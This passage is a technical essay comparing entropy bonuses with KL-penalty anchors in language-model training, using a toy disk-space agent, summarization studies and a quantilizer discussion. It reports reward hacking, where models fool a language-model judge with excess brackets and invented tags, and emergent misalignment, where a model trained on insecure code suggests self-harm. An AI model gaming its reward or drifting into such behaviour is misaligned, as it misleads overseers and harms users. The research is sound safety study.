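In successful runs the entropy bonus shrank and then settled, while in overoptimized runs it kept rising. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone does not prove this, because drifting into strange text may itself make a model less predictable. Their runs that rewarded low entropy are a better test. In the smaller model, rewarding low entropy prevented overoptimization at 10⁻⁶ and gave competitive summaries. In the larger model, it either stalled learning or allowed overoptimization, so it cannot simply replace an anchor.

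The entropy bonus also failed to limit how far the models moved from the original model. Their divergence grew almost linearly, whereas under a well-tuned KL penalty it eventually grew only very slowly. Çağatan and Akgün tried to restrain the larger model by tightening the training algorithm's limit on each update from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the model still overoptimized. The KL penalty needed careful tuning, since of two runs that differed only in penalty weight, one did well and the other overoptimized.

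This evidence comes from two small models, one task and an automated judge. Dividing the bonus by length also weakens it, so for a 40-token summary it counts a fortieth as much as the entropy part of a KL penalty with the same weight. But a stronger bonus is unlikely to help, because it would pull the model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

### Why SimPO works without a reference policy

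These results are puzzling because SimPO, a successful method for training language models on human preferences, has no reference policy. It learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Çağatan and Akgün show that it is an entropy bonus in another form. Solving the entropy-bonus policy π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/β) for the reward gives

r(a) = β ln π(a) + constant

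The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. A model can therefore learn from preferences by making β ln π(a) larger for the preferred answer. SimPO divides β by each answer's length and requires a minimum gap γ. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l of lengths |w| and |l|, training raises the quantity

β ln π(w)/|w| − β ln π(l)/|l| − γ

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which is derived from the KL penalty, instead raises

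β ln [π(w)/π(l)] − β ln [π₀(w)/π₀(l)]

The reference policy π₀ appears only in DPO's last term. Çağatan and Akgün tracked the log-ratio in that term during training and found it stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant such as γ can roughly replace it. They suggest the fixed data also stabilize training. The models in the summarization runs instead trained on their own outputs and could keep finding new ways to exploit the reward model.

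SimPO can still fail. On the summarization task, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every gap tested, and larger gaps made this worse. DPO worked at that rate. SimPO did well at the lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which suggests that small updates can partly replace an anchor by keeping the model near its starting point. But small updates don't fully explain SimPO's success, because one successful configuration used a higher learning rate than DPO.

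Even with a reference policy, training on fixed data can fail, since DPO can overoptimize. Huang, Zhan and colleagues reported that their χ² method keeps its performance over several passes through the data, but Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce this result.

### Weighting the two parts separately

Because a KL penalty splits into an entropy bonus and an average log-probability under the reference policy, developers can give each part its own weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use the objective

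E[r(a)] + α H(π) + β E[ln π₀(a)]

Setting α = β gives the ordinary anchor. The best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(β/α) exp(r(a)/α)

Giving the entropy bonus its own weight, α, is meant to stop models from giving nearly everyone the majority's answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. A reward learned from these preferences is ln 4 higher for the majority's answer. With an ordinary anchor at β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With α = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, which matches the population.

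The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on fixed preference data with β = 0.1 and various larger values of α. The baseline was DPO at a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each token separately. Separate weights gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairs of measures. They also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model could make many attempts. On one benchmark, a model trained with separate weights needed 84 attempts to match what ordinary DPO achieved in 128, although ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. A larger α also made the model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers were correct.

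Quality eventually fell as the entropy weight α rose, but the model never produced mostly nonsense, even when α was 11 times the reference weight β. The entropy term added variety while the reference term kept the text sensible. The experiments do not show that the entropy term works alone, because β was never zero.

Raising α above β amounts to adding an entropy bonus to an anchor, which makes the disk-space agent less safe. In the table, β stays at 0.25.

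| Entropy weight α | Destructive share |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 6 in a trillion |
| 0.25 (ordinary anchor) | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 69% |

Randomness that adds welcome variety to a story about a doctor can make an agent that issues commands delete a database. Lowering α, the weight on the entropy bonus, protects the data in this example, but in other tasks it can leave the agent relying on a single action that may do hidden harm.

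### Maximizing entropy at a fixed level of quality

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) removes the reference policy. Its method, QEMPO, maximizes the policy's entropy while keeping its average reward at least as high as that of a model trained with an ordinary KL penalty. The solution is π(a) ∝ exp(λ r(a)), the same as with an entropy bonus of weight 1/λ. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits divergence from the reference policy.

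The table covers four models trained on fixed preference data. It gives a quality score from GPT-4o, followed by an average of three diversity measures. Higher is better for both.

| Starting model | Ordinary KL penalty | Separate weights | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6.30; 40.4 | 6.29; 42.7 | 6.54; 42.9 | 6.43; 42.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 5.68; 41.8 | 5.15; 43.6 | 5.82; 43.8 | 5.55; 44.1 |
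| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.90; 37.0 | 7.82; 40.8 | 7.92; 38.7 | 7.96; 38.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 7.80; 38.0 | 6.71; 37.2 | 7.84; 39.2 | 7.31; 39.7 |

QEMPO improved diversity in every case without lowering quality, though its quality gains on the two larger models are within the variation between runs. The method of Slocum and colleagues was less reliable and lowered the quality of both Llama models. On fixed data, QEMPO trains almost exactly like SimPO, but without the gap and the division by length, so its success there fits the earlier pattern.

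When Pan and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to mathematics problems, entropy could rise too far in both versions, and the reward then fell sharply. Training could still improve the objective by making the model more random, even when answers earned no reward. The researchers fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. The model then matched an ordinarily trained one on the first attempt and did better over many attempts, especially on hard problems.

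This fix requires a reliable way to recognize correct answers, which the disk-space agent lacks. Every destructive command would count as a success under its proxy. The quality constraint would not help either, because the uniform policy's average proxy reward is 0.95, well above the anchored agent's 0.5. QEMPO would therefore choose commands uniformly and destroy data 90% of the time.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

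Researchers who train simulated robots from recorded data had already found a strong reason to use an anchor. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of actions and results and cannot try anything new. It has to estimate the value of actions missing from the record, with no way to test which estimates are wrong.

Suppose 900 commands never appear in the training data. Each is actually worth 0, but the agent's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 900 estimates will then be about 3.2 on average. An agent that maximizes its estimates will pick the command with the highest estimate, and an entropy bonus further encourages it to try commands outside the data. An anchor to the policy that produced the data keeps the agent among commands whose results it has seen.

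In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) built BRAC, a general algorithm that penalizes an agent for departing from the policy that collected its data. Replacing that penalty with the log-probability of the agent's own action turns BRAC into soft actor-critic, so the two differ in a single term. To create their data, they trained four kinds of simulated robot partway with soft actor-critic, which works when the agent can try actions and see the results. They then added noise and recorded datasets of a million steps each. Anchored agents that learned only from these records mostly did much better than the partly trained policies. Simple versions of the anchor were enough, and a fixed penalty weight did slightly better than one that adjusted itself.

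Later work kept the anchor but showed that it is not always sufficient. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that estimated values can still grow without limit under an anchor, and adds a penalty on steep changes in the estimates. The resulting method outperformed earlier anchored methods by 40% to 87%. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the BRAC experiments compared three ways to measure distance from the recorded behaviour, and none was consistently better. A successor, TD3+BC, simply penalizes the squared difference between the agent's action and the recorded one.

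### Reasoning models without an anchor

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped anchoring to a trusted policy and maintain entropy in other ways. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It omits the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. To avoid reward hacking, it replaces the learned reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other.

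*DAPO* removes the KL penalty and has no entropy bonus. It slows entropy collapse by changing the limit on each update. Standard algorithms let a token's probability rise by at most 20% of its current value, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while the limit hardly affects a token at 90%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. Together with four other changes, this took a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 50 points on a mathematics competition. The higher limit accounted for 2 of the 20 points. The experiments did not separately measure the effect of removing the KL penalty.

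According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Scaling Up RL* combines a weak KL penalty with *DAPO*'s higher upper clipping limit.

A model may stay close to its original policy even without a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* points out that training starts from that policy and rarely continues until the model stops changing. But without the penalty, the objective no longer favours staying close. If correct answers earn 1 and others 0, every policy that is always correct gets the same score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model may then forget abilities it had before training.

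An anchor can also preserve variety. In a toy problem with two separate groups of equally good actions, *On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that reinforcement learning with any positive KL weight kept both groups. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that turns questions into database queries. Without a KL penalty, the model's entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and its accuracy levelled off. With a penalty weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer.

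An anchor does not always stabilize training. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a model trained with a KL penalty still collapsed, and its reward fell to zero around step 900. The researchers suspect that the penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference policy on average but does not prevent the occasional destabilizing update. They tested only one penalty weight in this setting, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

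### Does dropping the anchor increase reward hacking?

The answer depends largely on how easily a model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. The first came from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and also rewarded proper formatting. The second replaced the correctness check with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the models' true accuracy on test problems.

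| Source of the reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program judged the answers, the KL penalty either made no difference or lowered accuracy, which supports the decision to drop it for such tasks. When a language model was the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty on steep slopes did best in every row, so anchoring is not the only way to prevent this.

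The result was similar with a learned reward model. When the researchers trained models of three sizes to follow general instructions, the KL penalty raised the share of answers that beat a reference answer from 12.8% to 16.9%, from 21.7% to 27.6%, and from 44.2% to 52.8%.

A reward that a program can check makes an anchor unnecessary only if the check covers everything that matters, as the disk-space proxy illustrates. In the smallest model, training without a penalty put too much emphasis on the easy formatting reward and too little on accuracy.

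According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when a checking program makes mistakes, anchoring to a reference policy guarantees that hacking stays rare only if hacking is rare under that policy and the permitted divergence is small.

### Anchors against emergent misalignment

An anchor can also help when the training data are bad. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may later suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

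Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty for diverging from the original, safe model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Another language model then judged its answers to unrelated questions and to new questions in the same field. Each figure below is the share of misaligned answers in a single run.

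| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% or more and also weakened the narrow behaviour. Such measurements warrant some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor features of the training data. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

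The KL penalty also discourages harmless changes. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. The model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary training, but 1% or less with the penalty. The penalty had small effects on more realistic tasks. It raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 44.6% and, under reinforcement learning, lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 90.7% to 87.7%.

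Changing the data worked better overall. Mixing in 5% ordinary, helpful examples reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned the swapped symbols. The examples were selected because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. The experiments did not include an entropy bonus.

The protection may also end when the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment returns after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

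## Why are the two confused, and how can they be told apart?

People confuse an entropy bonus with an anchor mainly because every anchor contains an entropy bonus and because researchers describe both in the same words. Popular explanations add to the confusion by attributing the safety of quantilizers to random choice. Asking four questions about a proposed method is usually enough to tell the two apart.

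### One penalty with two purposes

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They rewarded each summary with a learned reward model's score minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model.

They gave two reasons for this penalty. It "acts as an entropy bonus", which encourages exploration and keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Both reasons are sound, but a plain entropy bonus would provide only the first benefit. A reader who remembers only that benefit could conclude that any source of randomness would work as well as the penalty.

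*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a lemma titled "Equivalence of KL Penalty and Entropy Bonus", but the lemma's formula still includes a term that depends on the reference policy. The paper concludes that an anchored policy cannot collapse because it gives some probability to every action the reference allows, but that probability can be negligible. If two actions are equally likely under the reference and one earns one unit less reward, then with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.01, that action is about 10⁴³ times less likely under the optimal anchored policy.

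Some developers consider an anchor only for its effect on entropy, not to keep the finished model close to trusted behaviour. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, describes a KL term as another way to control entropy. The team had found an ordinary entropy bonus unstable. With the same bonus weight, entropy fell when a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics alone and grew excessively when the data also included code. The team then rejected the KL term because it mainly hindered training. *ReToolSQL* used its temporary KL penalty to slow the loss of entropy.

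An anchor does not reliably produce variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) shows that under common settings, the best policy under a KL penalty puts most of its probability on a single group of high-reward outputs. Suppose two answers are both correct and earn the same reward, but the reference gives one a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The anchored policy keeps those proportions at any β, with an entropy of 0.056 nats. With an entropy bonus instead, the answers would be equally likely and the entropy would be 0.693 nats. The penalty can therefore preserve variety already in the reference, but it does not create any.

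The second reason that Stiennon and colleagues gave is also easy to mistake for a safety argument. It concerns the region where the reward model is accurate, which can move. In their study, people compared summaries from several sources, including the policy then in training, and the researchers retrained the reward model as comparisons accumulated. A trusted policy, by contrast, has to stay fixed, and its behaviour has to be acceptable as well as familiar. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives the KL term two roles. It keeps the point about the reward model but replaces exploration with limiting how far the policy moves during training.

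### The same words for both

"Soft" has at least two meanings. In soft actor-critic, it refers to a smoothed maximum, which produces the entropy bonus. In soft optimization, it means pursuing a goal only to a limited degree. An agent can be soft in the first sense and still destroy data 98.5% of the time, as the disk-space agent does at β = 0.25. Some alignment researchers also call ordinary stochastic gradient descent a soft optimizer because its random steps leave it hovering around the best solution, but that kind of randomness is no reason to expect safe behaviour either.

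"Temperature" can refer to β in either objective, but raising β moves an agent with an entropy bonus towards uniform choice and an anchored agent towards the trusted policy. The word also has a separate meaning when a finished language model generates text, where a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely next token. Stiennon and colleagues used zero for their final human evaluations because it worked better than higher settings. The summaries that people judged therefore involved no random choice, although the penalty had acted as an entropy bonus during training.

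Both methods can be called "regularized" because the word covers any added term that restrains the policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "KL regularization" both for encouraging random exploration with a uniform reference and for preserving good behaviour with a pretrained one. The paper explains the difference, but readers can't tell from the name alone which is meant. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) avoids this ambiguity in its comparison runs by using one coefficient for exploration and another for closeness to the reference.

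### Popular descriptions of quantilizers

*explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes an agent that ranks a set of possible actions by usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction. According to the post, this random choice is how quantilizers avoid extreme behaviour.

Followed literally, these steps describe a uniform quantilizer, which destroys data every time in the disk-space example. The post later suggests training an AI to generate actions that people would take. But it treats this as a way to fill in the list, and counts the restriction to human actions partly as a loss of effectiveness, even though the safety guarantee depends on it. Alignment researchers' own short definition makes the restriction central, describing a quantilizer as an agent that selects reasonably effective actions from a distribution of human-like ones.

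Commenters on the post supply the missing guarantee, which holds relative to a safe reference. One commenter suggests skipping the very best actions and sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. The disk-space example shows how much this advice depends on the reference. If the percentiles count commands, all 100 commands in that band are destructive. If they measure probability under the trusted policy, every destructive command lies above the band, so the agent never runs one. (This works only because the proxy puts all the harmful commands at the very top. A reply to the suggestion points out that there will usually be bad actions lower down as well.)

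The reference policy also determines whether a quantilizer is useful. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick make coffee half the time. An agent that imitates the best quarter of their attempts should succeed more often than they do. If the reference were random motor commands instead, even the best quarter would mostly make the robot twitch without making coffee.

### Researchers disagree about what the penalty is for

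Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models, and that the KL penalty is justified because it turns the problem into Bayesian inference. In an online discussion of this argument, several alignment researchers gave different reasons for using the penalty.

Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the summarization study, argued that training should often end with a zero-entropy policy, because the best action is not random. If a user needs several different answers, he would put that into the reward, for instance by rewarding an answer for solving the problem when earlier ones have failed. He saw staying close to the original text distribution as a shortcut. He thought the penalty was useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

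Evan Hubinger disagreed. He argued that if people may never be able to give good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, then staying close to existing data is an important defence against optimizing for bad feedback. He also wants some models to remain predictors of the world, and the penalty lets developers interpret training as picking out one of the model's existing conditional predictions. But the reward may not determine which prediction training picks out. For example, a reward for helpfulness fits both text by a helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful.

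Tomek Korbak defended preserving the distribution for its own sake. Human writing may already roughly match human preferences, in which case the reward model only has to make small corrections and be accurate on similar text. He traced the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. Staying close to human text may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge, but he allowed that it may be only a means to an end for one that makes decisions in the world. Other participants drew a similar distinction between a weather forecaster, which should spread its probability over several outcomes, and a program looking for the shortest path through a maze, which should just return it.

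Jacob Hilton expected that any reasonable way of keeping the policy close to where it started would work, including the limit on each update in proximal policy optimization. Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties. One experiment on overoptimization supports Hilton. Adding a KL penalty did not change how true quality varied with distance from the original model, so stopping training early worked just as well, although the result was sensitive to the training settings. Later practice has also moved toward Hilton's view. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that recent recipes for tool-using agents often drop the penalty and limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples. In one project Lambert worked on, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

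Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the reward. If the disk-space operator could repair the proxy, Christiano's approach would be best, and the agent could always run the single most useful harmless command. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. But while the proxy is faulty, Hubinger's argument is stronger, because better exploration helps the agent find the destructive commands. Hilton's point holds for ordinary performance, but the evidence for it comes from average quality, which is a poor guide to rare disasters.

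Some alignment researchers add that developers adopted the KL penalty because text became incoherent without it, and got something close to quantilizing by accident. If so, they may drop the penalty once they no longer need it for fluency, without realizing that it was also a safeguard.

### Four tests for a proposed method

The table gives the answers to four questions about the disk-space agent and the summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues trained. The answers follow from the identities that relate the two penalties.

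| Question | Entropy bonus (disk-space agent) | Anchor (disk-space agent) | Summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do as β grows without limit? | Chooses uniformly | Copies the administrators | Writes like the original model |
| Does relisting the actions change its behaviour? | Yes | No | No, if the original model's probabilities adjust |
| Does a rare harmful action stay rare? | No | Yes, if β is high enough | No guarantee |
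| Would a deterministic trusted policy be penalized? | Yes | No | No |

**Making β very large** reveals the reference policy, because the reward no longer matters. This test also works on mixed objectives. If the disk-space operator uses an anchor and an entropy bonus of equal weight and raises both together, the destructive share settles at 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the administrators' rate. The mixture therefore does not anchor the operator to the administrators' policy, even though that policy appears in the formula.

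A method that keeps resetting its reference can pass this test and still drift, so the operator should also check for drift as the number of updates grows.

One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* raised the problem of relisting, in which an AI could produce thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The commenter compared this to their children, who earn points for trying new foods and argue about how small a change makes an old food new. With a uniform reference, relisting would make the dangerous action more likely. If one command in 1,000 is destructive and the agent adds 9,000 variants of it, the chance that a uniform choice is destructive rises from 0.1% to 90%.

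The reply to the commenter was that a quantilizer should sample from a learned model of what trusted people do, so extra variants gain nothing. This is true of the trusted people's real policy but may not hold for a learned model. If the model gives every unfamiliar command a probability of at least one in a billion, a million variants have a combined probability of at least 0.1%. This test is therefore worth running on the actual reference model as well as on the formula.

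The operator has to run this test at the penalty weight that training will use, since the disk-space anchor works at β = 0.25 but fails at 0.03. That weight is not always known in advance. Lambert notes that the first work to train language models on human feedback set a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it. With a target of 2 nats, the disk-space agent would destroy data about 18% of the time.

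The summarizer has no guarantee because its reward model's score has no upper limit. Suppose β is 0.1 and all summaries score about the same except a harmful one, which scores 2 units higher and which the original model would write once in a billion attempts. Training with the penalty multiplies the odds of that summary by exp(2/0.1), or about 485 million, so the trained model writes it about a third of the time.

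Passing this test for single outputs may not be enough for an agent that carries out long plans. A commenter on *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so a model can still write long, natural-sounding paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The simulated teacher that learned to send empty replies fits this suspicion, since continuing the pattern used almost none of its KL budget. The operator should therefore ask how rare the whole harmful plan is under the reference, rather than how unusual each step looks.

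**A deterministic trusted policy.** Suppose careful administrators always empty the same cache. An agent that copies them has zero entropy and earns no bonus. At β = 0.25 its total is 0.5, compared with 2.68 for an agent that picks commands at random, so the entropy bonus penalizes safe behaviour for being predictable. An anchor to these administrators does not penalize the agent that copies them.

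The same anchor would also stop the agent from doing better, since any other command has an infinite penalty. Rudner and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem in simulated control tasks. They fixed a reference policy whose average actions reached 60% of the best possible performance, then narrowed its spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the training updates grew very large, and learning became unstable or stopped. If two policies draw actions from bell curves of equal width σ with centres a distance d apart, their KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). For a shift of 0.1, this is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.001. An operator who wants the agent to improve on the administrators therefore needs a reference that gives some probability to other acceptable actions.
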